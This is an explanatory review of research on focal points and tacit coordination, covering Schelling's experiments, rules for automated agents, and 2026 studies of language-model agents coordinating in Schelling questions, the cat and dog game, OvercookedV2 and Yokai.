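The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) describes his best-known experiments. In one, people had to divide 100 objects into two piles in the same way as an unseen partner. There are 101 ways to do this, but more than 75% of people made two piles of 50. When Schelling asked for any positive whole number, two-fifths of people answered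 1. On a grid of sixteen squares, 24 out of 41 people ticked the upper left square.

Schelling thought that finding a focal point took both logic and imagination. There is a logical reason to choose 1 from the positive whole numbers, since it is the smallest, but most people also choose heads over tails without any such reason. Zuckerman and colleagues object that later theories explain such choices only after the fact. A theorist can say that heads has priority by custom, but could have said the same about tails if most people had chosen that. Developers who want to know what an agent will find salient therefore have to test it.

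### Picking, guessing and coordinating

People might give the same answer because they have similar tastes. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this in *The Nature of Salience* by asking two groups open questions such as "choose a year". One group tried to match a partner's answers, and the other had no reason to. The first group's answers matched significantly more often.

In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, compared three tasks in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham:

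- pickers choose any option and earn its points whatever anyone else does;
- guessers earn points only if they correctly guess what their partner chose;
- coordinators know that both partners earn points if they choose the same option, and that otherwise neither does.

The researchers measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

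Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For example, when Zuckerman and colleagues asked "Heads or tails?", 23 people chose heads and 7 chose tails. The index is (23 × 22 + 7 × 6) / (30 × 29), or about 0.63. Multiplying it by the number of options, here 2, gives a normalised index of 1.26. The normalised index is about 1 when people choose at random and equals the number of options when they all agree.

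The normalised index averaged 1.12 for pickers, 1.27 for guessers and 1.85 for coordinators in Amsterdam, and 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18 in Nottingham. The two cities were given different questions, and people apparently solved them in different ways. Nottingham's guessers had similar ideas about what other people would choose, which could account for most of the coordinators' success. Amsterdam's guessers agreed only slightly more than its pickers, so the coordinators there must have used something else.

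Economists have a theory for each pattern. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player predicts what a less reflective player would choose and then matches it. In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would work best if both partners followed it. Cognitive hierarchy theory fits the Nottingham averages better, and team reasoning fits the Amsterdam averages better.

### Programming focal points into agents

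Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, tried to give automated agents general rules for finding focal points. Their work uses four properties:

- uniqueness, when an option is the only one with some property;
- uniqueness complement, when an option is the only one without some property;
- centrality, when the other options lie symmetrically around it;
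- extremeness, when an option has the most or the least of something.

Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, for instance, only Ontario is outside the United States, so it is a uniqueness complement.

Kraus and colleagues built one method for finding focal points with decision theory, which makes payoffs easier to take into account, and another with step-logic, which better represents how hard a solution is to find. They tested both in randomly generated situations and concluded that focal points can be an effective rule of thumb. In one task, two robots had to choose the same object from a small set, and they did so in a very high percentage of cases.

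Zuckerman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, don't find this result very surprising, because two agents running the same algorithm will reach the same answer. They therefore tested whether an agent could match people's choices. In their main game, about 275 people saw a coloured grid with three identical piles of money and tried to choose the same pile as other players. One agent learned directly from descriptions of the grids and did little better than chance. Another first scored each pile for properties such as nearness, centrality and unusual colour, then learned how much weight people gave to each property. It predicted people's choices correctly 28 percentage points more often.

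The learned weights also worked on a different grid with patterns instead of colours, where the second agent was correct about 62% of the time, compared with about 45% for an agent that used the focal-point rules without learned weights. People seem to use such properties, but developers cannot easily guess how much each one matters.

### Language models and the same questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orderings of the options. Their main comparison pooled the answers of seven models whose weights are public (three Llama, two Qwen and two GPT-oss). These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

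The pooled models agreed more than people did when picking. When guessing or coordinating, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models from the same family agreed more. The table gives the average normalised index for people, the three Llama models together, and the two Qwen models together.

| Questions | Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
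|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still do better than single model families at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions. In these averages, however, only Qwen's coordinating score is below the human one, and the difference is tiny.

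The models' scores also change much less between tasks than people's do. In Amsterdam, people's agreement rose from 1.12 to 1.85 when they tried to coordinate, while Qwen's rose only from 1.77 to 1.92. Much of the agreement between related models therefore seems to come from shared tendencies that are present even when the task doesn't call for coordination.

Those habits often differ from people's. One Nottingham question lists Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. For the five places that include Ontario, people preferred Florida, while the models tended to choose the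 first one listed.

Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B to see how they would do together. When the goal was to coordinate, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than that of people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions. As in Hanabi, agents that agree with each other can still be poor partners for people.

### Does more reasoning help?

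The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Aharon and colleagues found no clear evidence that more reasoning improved coordination, and sometimes it made coordination worse. At higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. Models often justified this choice by assuming that another language model would do the same.

That assumption may be correct, but it doesn't help if the partner's list is in a different order. The experiment may also have overstated how well the habit works, because it used only three orders per question. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options. About a third of all pairs of its runs have the same order, so they match. The others match about one time in five, when two orders happen to begin with the same option. The normalised index then averages about 2.3, higher than the human average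 for coordinating in Nottingham. If every run had its own random order, the same habit would score only about 1. A score near 2 is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised a focal point.

### Prompts about salience and culture

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The salience prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. The all-features prompt defined the four properties from the earlier work on automated agents and told the model to look first for a unique option, then an extreme one, then a central one, then a uniqueness complement. The culture prompt told the model it was in or from the city in question and asked it to choose as a local person would. These are the scores for coordinating.

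| Prompt | Amsterdam: Llama / Qwen | Nottingham: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2.24 / 1.92 | 2.50 / 2.14 |
| Salience | 2.39 / 2.17 | 2.29 / 1.69 |
| All features | 2.17 / 2.08 | 2.05 / 1.77 |
| Culture | 2.59 / 2.80 | 2.66 / 2.31 |

The culture prompt helped in every case and brought the pool of seven models up to or above the human level. With it, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. The other two prompts had little effect on the pool.

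It is hard to tell which part of the culture prompt made the difference. The basic coordination prompt says the partner is another language model, while the culture prompt says the partner is a person from the same city. Some of the improvement could come from this change. Local knowledge can also lead a model away from the obvious answer. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 instead of 2000 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

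The salience prompt sometimes made models agree on an option that few people had chosen. On the question about places, it led them to choose Ontario almost every time when picking or guessing. When coordinating, they scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would usually have failed to match them. In another question, the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. The prompt led models towards "nothing", while people overwhelmingly coordinated on money.

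### Focal points when interests conflict

In the Bargaining Table game, two players divide the disks on a board. Each player privately assigns every disk to either themselves or the other player. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. There are many ways to agree, but each player would like to have more of the disks.

One natural focal point is to give each disk to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues compared several strategies for the blue player, using university students' recorded choices for the orange player.

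| Blue player | Blue earns | Orange earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Gives each disk to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The model behaved much like the player who went by distance. As with the city questions, more reasoning did not increase the total. However, the greedy player earned the most for itself, because the students often let it have disks. If both players claim everything, they lose 41.6 between them. Players can use a focal point to agree, but one who expects the other to give way may still do better by ignoring it.

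### Agreeing on what counts as salient

Focal points are unreliable without an agreement because agents may notice different things. Aharon and colleagues show formally that if two players rank the options differently by how much they stand out, there may be no single focal point for them. Even with the same ranking, they need a way to break ties. Developers could deal with both problems by agreeing on which features to consult and in what order.

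The all-features prompt was an agreement of this kind, and it lowered both families' scores for coordinating on the Nottingham questions. One likely reason is that it didn't specify which properties count. Among the five years, 1979 is the only prime and 2000 is the only one beginning with a 2, so an agent that looks for a unique option first can choose either.

A better rule would name the features exactly. Delivery robots that have to choose the same depot could take the one with the most space, breaking ties by choosing the one furthest north and then the one with the lowest registration number. This ordering convention works as long as every robot has it, whether or not a stranger would find the chosen depot salient. The developers also have to decide where payoffs come in the order, since the option with the highest payoff may not be the one whose wording stands out, as in some of Hayler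 and colleagues' games.

**Shuffled lists.** A rule about position in a list fails if agents receive the list in different orders. Zuckerman and colleagues give an example with the numbers 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13, where each number gets a point for every way in which it stands out. The number 100 gets three points, because it is in the middle of the list, is the largest, and is the only one with three digits. The number 8 gets two, as the smallest and the only one with a single digit. If the order is instead 18, 13, 8, 15, 100, the middle number is 8, so 8 gets three points and 100 gets two. Two agents with identical rules would therefore choose different numbers if they received the list in these different orders. The rule "take the largest number" avoids this problem because it gives 100 in any order.

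**Translation.** Agents that break ties by alphabetical order can choose differently if they use different languages. Given an apple and a pear, an English-speaking agent would take the apple, but a French-speaking agent would take the pear, because *poire* comes before *pomme*. Similarly, whether a number is round depends on the unit, since 100 kilometres is about 62 miles.

Word order and reading direction also affect which option people choose. When Zuckerman and colleagues changed their question to "Tails or heads?", 13 people chose heads and 16 chose tails. Someone who saw the first wording would match someone who saw the second about 47% of the time, slightly less often than if both had tossed a coin. The researchers also repeated Schelling's sixteen-square experiment with 81 students who wrote from right to left. Forty chose the upper left corner, but 32 chose the upper right, which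 had not been a focal point in Schelling's results. Registration numbers and map coordinates are safer because they can stay the same in every language.

**Different descriptions of the same scene.** The economist Michael Bacharach pointed out that a feature can guide a choice only if the player notices it. Suppose one of eight bricks is made of a different material and another is the only blue one. An agent with a camera would probably choose the blue brick, while an agent that reads a stock list might choose the one with the unusual material. Developers should therefore rely only on features that all the agents record.

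A convention such as "choose the nearest object" also needs a definition of distance. In a trial of the game with the piles of money, robotics students often chose a pile in the same row or column as their starting square, even when another was fewer steps away. They explained that turning takes extra effort for a robot, so they judged distance differently from someone counting squares. The players in that game started from the same square, but robots in different places may each be nearest to a different object.

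Agents may also miss some of the options. Suppose two agents each have a 90% chance of detecting each of five objects, independently of each other. If both take the largest object they can see, they match about 82% of the time. A rule based on the middle object is more fragile, because missing any one of the five leaves four objects and no middle. A rule based on uniqueness can also fail, because an agent that misses one of two blue objects will treat the other as the only one.

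## Can language-model agents work out a common convention by reasoning alone?

Besides picking the option that stands out, a language model can read the rules of a game, reason about what a partner might do, and then choose an action or write a program. Two studies from November 2026 tested how well this works for agents that share no convention, and got conflicting results. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models often failed to coordinate even in tiny games. Chirra and colleagues found that newer models wrote programs that coordinated with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2 and Yokai better than any earlier method. Both studies come from the same Oxford group and share two researchers, so different ideas of what coordination is probably don't explain the disagreement.

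### The cat and dog game

Hayler and colleagues' main test is the cat and dog game that Hu and colleagues had used to explain off-belief learning. Alice knows whether the animal behind a barrier is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't see it. She can signal which it is with a light at no loss of points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game. Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or take a certain 0.5 points instead.

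| What the players do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alice uses the light, and both know the code | 10 |
| Alice removes the barrier, and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice uses the light, and Bob takes the 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the light, and Bob guesses without knowing the code | 0 |

If Bob reads the light correctly with probability *r*, Alice earns 20*r* − 10 on average by signalling. This is more than the 5 she nets by paying to remove the barrier only if *r* is above 3/4. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so without an agreement Alice has no reason to put *r* above 1/2, and she should remove the barrier. She should signal only if she has good evidence that more than three-quarters of partners use the same code.

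Hayler and colleagues tested models in two ways. As a text agent, the model receives the rules and its role, then chooses each move during the game. As a code agent, the model writes a program for both roles in a single step before the game starts, and the program then plays without the model. In both cases, the researchers told the model in the prompt that the agent would play with independently produced partners and asked for a high score with them.

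In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Although Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that a guaranteed 5 was very safe, it went for the 10, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 saw that the light was on and called "on" for dog the natural convention, reasoning that a light is an active warning. It guessed dog without considering the 0.5, and the pair lost 10 points.

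Each model also played the same position 100 times, which showed what it usually did. Several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on whether the animal was a cat or a dog, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which it was. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, came closest to the best strategy. They usually removed the barrier as Alice and declined to guess from the light as Bob.

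More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because the model more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. More reasoning helped newer models, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often these models removed the barrier.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
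| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

### Failures in seven of nine games

Hayler and colleagues ran nine small games with text agents, using the same model in both roles. They counted a game as a failure if the score was low enough to show that coordination had broken down, such as 0 or below in the cat and dog game.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
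|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Signal, or pay to reveal | 53% | 9% |
| Ad hoc conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds, with time to form a code | 4% | 16% |
| The same, with scrambled signals | Form a code although Alice cannot see which signal her button produces | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards, where the payoffs favour one code | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
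| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% |
| Matrix game | Choose a matching row and column | 34% | 22% |
| Narrow tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted levers | Match levers over ten rounds, each with its own numbering | 2% | 2% |

The researchers describe the failure rates as high in all the games except the last two. They justify this strict standard by the simplicity of the games. In the ad hoc conventions game, always revealing the answer earns 50 over the ten rounds, while Grok averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, so a developer who cared only about the average would prefer these agents to cautious ones. The matrix game is also unusual because it has several equally good solutions and no principled way to choose among them.

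The cat and dog result is harder to excuse because Grok averaged −0.75, less than it would have earned by ending every game immediately.

### Alphabetical order and the red arrow

The code agents often wrote programs that relied on some ordering. In the cat and dog game, a common program put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant cat. Other programs treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so an unlit lamp meant cat.

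The ad hoc conventions game shows the same problem. It has a blue lever and a red one, and the signals are a square and a circle, listed in that order. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the first signal with the first lever, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro used alphabetical order, which puts "circle" before "square", so a circle meant blue. Gemini's reason was that alphabetical order, unlike list order, doesn't depend on how somebody wrote the prompt. This is a good argument, but it only helps if the partner uses it too.

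Explicitly agreeing to use alphabetical order would fix that mismatch, but an agent that reads the rules in German would reverse the codes for cat and dog, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Wording affected the models' choices even when the payoffs stayed the same. Hayler and colleagues translated the cat and dog game into German and, in another version, replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light. With coloured lights, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B removed it less often and ended the game more often. The German version strengthened that tendency in Qwen3-14B.

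The models' shared habits sometimes helped. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, most programs matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 when they played together, above the 8 that the safe fallback guarantees. A trained agent that ignores names could not have found this solution. But in the original Tiny Hanabi, the best code reverses this, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs chose the best code while others kept the alphabetical order, and the average dropped to 6.48, below the guaranteed 8.

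In another game, one lever pays 1.01, the highest payoff available, and a big red arrow points to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that consistently chose the better-paid option in this and similar games. Either choice would have been fine if every model had made it, but the models had no common rule for what to do when the best-paid option is not the most conspicuous one.

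Language-model agents did well in the hint-guess game, where the obvious meaning of a signal is enough. One player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which card the other should pick from theirs. Most models showed the card most similar to the target, as people do, and scored about as well as people. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 once showed the card 1C because the target was 1C, and its partner, Grok 4.1 Fast, picked 2A. Grok had sorted both hands into lists, seen that 1C came second in Claude's, and picked the second card in its own.

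### Copies and strangers

If copies of one model all find the same code natural, they can use it with each other and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each text agent that its partner was an identical copy with a different role.

With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the barrier about half the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, the models also guessed more often instead of taking the 0.5. They behaved as if they had a consistent idea of the natural code, although they did not. Developers who deploy copies should therefore choose the code themselves, because telling the copies about each other can worsen the results.

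Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the text agents in the original game. Because it always used "on" for cat, it coordinated with itself but did badly with other models.

The programs allow a more direct comparison. Hayler and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) each write six programs for every game. The table gives averages across the models.

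| Game | One program in both roles | Separate programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad hoc conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

Separate programs from the same model did clearly better together than programs from different models in the cat and dog game and in ad hoc conventions. In the other games, it made little difference whether a program's partner came from the same model. In the narrow tunnel, programs from different models did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

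Scores also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the cat and dog game, Gemini's programs earned the full 10 with each other and GPT-5.2's earned 9.54, but Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.5. These figures are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. With other models' programs, Gemini's averaged −1.63 and GPT-5.2's −3.03, so a strong habit helps a model coordinate with its own copies but not with other models.

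Two programs for the narrow tunnel show how this happens. In Claude Opus 4.5's program, the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's, that player goes first. If Claude's program controls the player heading right, both players wait. If the roles are reversed, both try to enter the narrow part at once and get stuck. Each program works perfectly with itself, and each model, in its reasoning, described its rule as one that others would infer from the players' directions.

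### Two hours to write and test a program

Chirra and colleagues also asked models to write programs, but gave them tools to run and revise their work, the same coding tools that the models' makers sell to programmers. Each run went as follows:

1. The model receives the rules of the game and a template for the program, but cannot see the simulator's source code or use the internet.
2. It writes a program, plays it against itself, studies the results and revises it, for up to two hours. It also keeps a log of why it made each change.
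3. It leaves the version that it thinks will do best with strangers, even if another version scored higher in self-play.
4. The researchers pair the program with programs from other runs, for 1,024 games per pairing. The model makes no decisions during these games.

The next table gives inter-seed cross-play scores. The first score column shows the best result from any earlier method, including three that train an agent with a varied population of partners. OvercookedV2 and Yokai use different scales.

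| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
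| Yokai, nine cards | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, nine cards, from memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, sixteen cards | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with themselves and 137 with programs from other runs, so incompatible conventions hardly lowered their scores. In the version of Yokai where players have to remember the cards, the two strongest models also beat the human pairs' average of 5.7, though that average comes from only 25 games. Results were weaker in Hanabi, where the best models' programs, without any supplied convention, averaged between 19 and 20 with each other, about five points below the best trained agents.

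The programs mostly coordinated without guessing a partner's private code. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe starts the dish, and the other works out the recipe from what is in the pot. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs presses the recipe button when the pot is empty or when the other cook adds the wrong ingredient.

The Test-Time kitchens have no button, so the cooks have to form a convention as they play. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs sends signals by placing markers on counters. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps after a complete signal, or the partner starts the wrong dish, the program tries a different pattern, up to four times. Another program, playing the cook who cannot see the recipe, keeps 17 possible explanations of the partner's behaviour, including that the partner's signals mean nothing, and updates their probabilities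 after each delivery. Neither program needs to know the partner's code at the start.

### New partners and new kitchens

Runs of one model may share habits, so Chirra and colleagues also paired programs from different models. In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai they tested, these pairs beat the best earlier method's inter-seed score, though some scored lower than in self-play. The best pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies. This is nearly the opposite of the older models' result in the cat and dog game, where programs from different companies averaged below zero.

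The models might have read about the six kitchens during training, so the researchers designed two new ones, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which need a more open-ended mix of skills.

| Agents | Block Grid: self-play / cross-play | Pipeline Cook: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in ordinary self-play | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
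| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

In the Block Grid kitchens, the trained agents scored highest of all the agents when paired with their own partners and lowest when paired with strangers. The language models were somewhat less efficient with their own partners but kept most of their score when the partner changed. These kitchens did not exist when the language models were trained, so the models could not have memorised solutions to them.

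Chirra and colleagues also asked the models what they knew about OvercookedV2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, describe their coordination problems or reconstruct their layouts, yet its programs beat all earlier methods. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly. These results make simple memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out help from training in general, because a model can use what it has learned without being able to recall the source. The original Overcooked is also much older and better known, and the researchers did not run a similar test for Yokai.

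### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues mainly used models such as GPT-5.2, while Chirra and colleagues used their successors. To measure how much the newer models mattered, Chirra and colleagues had some of them write a program in one step without running it, as in the older study. GPT-6 Astra's untested programs still beat the best trained agents in nine of ten games, with Hanabi the exception. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse, averaging −346 in one kitchen.

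But newer models have not solved the cat and dog game. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe fallback of removing the barrier only 11% of the time at high reasoning effort, the same setting at which it wrote successful programs for the kitchens.

Programs revised through repeated testing scored higher in cross-play than the first version submitted for testing in all 30 comparisons, and higher than programs written in one step in 25. First versions beat the one-step programs in only eight comparisons, so the coding tools alone did not help much.

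Self-play tests improve results with strangers, even though self-play produces private conventions in trained agents. One reason is that many early programs played badly. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol's cross-play score rose from 69 for one-step programs to 155 after revision, while its self-play score rose from 93 to 180. The gap between the two stayed at about 25 points, so nearly all the improvement came from better cooking.

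Models can also use the time to test a convention against partners they write themselves. In the same kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not interpret its two-marker signal. It then added the rule for switching patterns. Its self-play score was 180 after both this change and the next, so self-play alone would not have shown whether either change was useful. One alternative partner, which signalled by the number of markers, remained incompatible.

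The number of official tests does not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 25 per program and Claude Fable 5.1 about eight, but Fable's programs did better.

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) had already found that language-model agents did well when the right action depended mainly on the surroundings, but struggled when they had to consider a partner's beliefs and intentions. Much of cooking is the first kind of problem, because a half-filled pot needs another onion no matter who put the first one in.

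The payoffs in the kitchens also favour caution more strongly than those in the cat and dog game. Pressing the recipe button reduces the payoff by 5, while each dish adds or subtracts 20. If each dish needs one press, a private signal is better than the button only if the partner reads it correctly more than 7/8 of the time, compared with 3/4 in the cat and dog game. Cooks also have time to notice and correct a misunderstanding, while Bob has only one guess.

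The type of game cannot be the whole explanation. The new programs did well in the Test-Time kitchens and Yokai, which both depend on interpreting a partner. The older models' programs also had ten rounds to adapt in ad hoc conventions, but those from different models averaged only 25.5, half of what they would have earned by always revealing the answer.

Both studies told models that they would meet strangers. Hayler and colleagues warned, in their instructions for programs, that coordination often fails when programs adopt incompatible conventions or assign roles arbitrarily. Chirra and colleagues told the models not to assume that partners used the same strategy, roles or signals, to rely on evidence they could observe during play, and to treat the self-play score only as a check on basic skill.

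They also tried asking the models for the highest self-play score instead. Across the six kitchens, more capable models had higher self-play scores, but their scores dropped more when they were paired with other runs. The same abilities that produced flexible partners also produced more specialised private conventions when the instructions asked for high self-play scores. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the researchers also kept the program with the best self-play score instead of letting the model choose.

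### What remains confounded

No model took both tests under the same conditions. GPT-5.2 did not get two hours to revise a program for OvercookedV2, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have no published results in the cat and dog game. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both studies, but they chose single moves in the cat and dog game and wrote programs for OvercookedV2. An obvious next experiment would have the new coding agents write programs for the cat and dog game, with and without test runs and with each version of the instructions. If they still chose to signal, the type of game would be the likely reason.

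The successful agents also had guidance beyond their own reasoning. Every run in Chirra and colleagues' study received the same advice about working with strangers, though the wording varied. The advice named no signal or role, but it told all the agents to avoid private conventions, much like the training rules that developers might agree on. Nobody has measured how well the agents' programs would work with those of a developer who had asked only for a high score.

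The partners also received the same description of the game and the same program template, and their makers had trained them on much of the same public text. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. Rival developers in late 2026 may well have that much in common, but a warehouse robot with older software or a model trained mostly on different material might not.

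## Do conventions written in plain language hold across developers?

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents advice about strangers as a short text in plain English. Rival developers could agree on such a text and add it to their agents' prompts without sharing code or training. It could contain general principles, such as avoiding arbitrary signals, or specific conventions, such as what a hint means in a card game. In tests so far, general principles have mostly made agents more cautious. Specific conventions have helped agents work together much more closely, but only when the agents follow the same text and are capable enough to apply it.

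### General principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a "coordination-friendly definition", a short set of principles that mentions no particular game. Under their version, agents avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To check for this, an agent asks whether a different signal could do the same job as the one it plans to use, and whether players in symmetrical positions could swap roles. The researchers add in a note that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent must judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

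In the cat and dog game, the convention "on means cat" fails the test because "on means dog" would work just as well. Removing the barrier passes because Bob can then see the animal.

The researchers added this text to the prompts of two models that chose their moves during play, with the same model in both roles. Each cell shows the result without the text, then with it.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | Grok 4.1 Fast: average score | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2: average score |
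|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 53% → 0% | −0.8 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Ad hoc conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.4 → 8.2 | 10% → 18% | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.8 → 7.8 | 20% → 13% | 7.9 → 7.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −150 → −16 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
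| Matrix game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Permuted levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Grok failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. Some of these changes are only one or two plays out of 50 or 100. In Brittle Bridge, Grok failed more often because each player waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved, because waiting loses one point per turn while a collapsed bridge loses 1,000.

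GPT-5.2 got worse in Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs favour one code. The note leaves the agent to judge whether a signal is essential or arbitrary, and GPT-5.2 may have avoided an essential one.

The clearest evidence that such a text can work across companies comes from the cat and dog game. Hayler and colleagues tested all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, including each model with itself. The pairs averaged about 3.3 points without the text, but with it every pair scored 5 in all five of its games. Showing the models examples of good teamwork from three other games instead raised the average only to about 4.3, and some pairs still scored below zero.

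With the text, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 4.47 to 4.92 as reasoning effort increased, whereas without it the score fell.

### Little effect on programs

The same text helped models much less when they wrote a program before the game. In the cat and dog game, the average score for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. But the gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed only in that game and the one with the red arrow. Hayler and colleagues found that the models changed their programs in response to the text but rarely covered the unusual cases, which caused failures.

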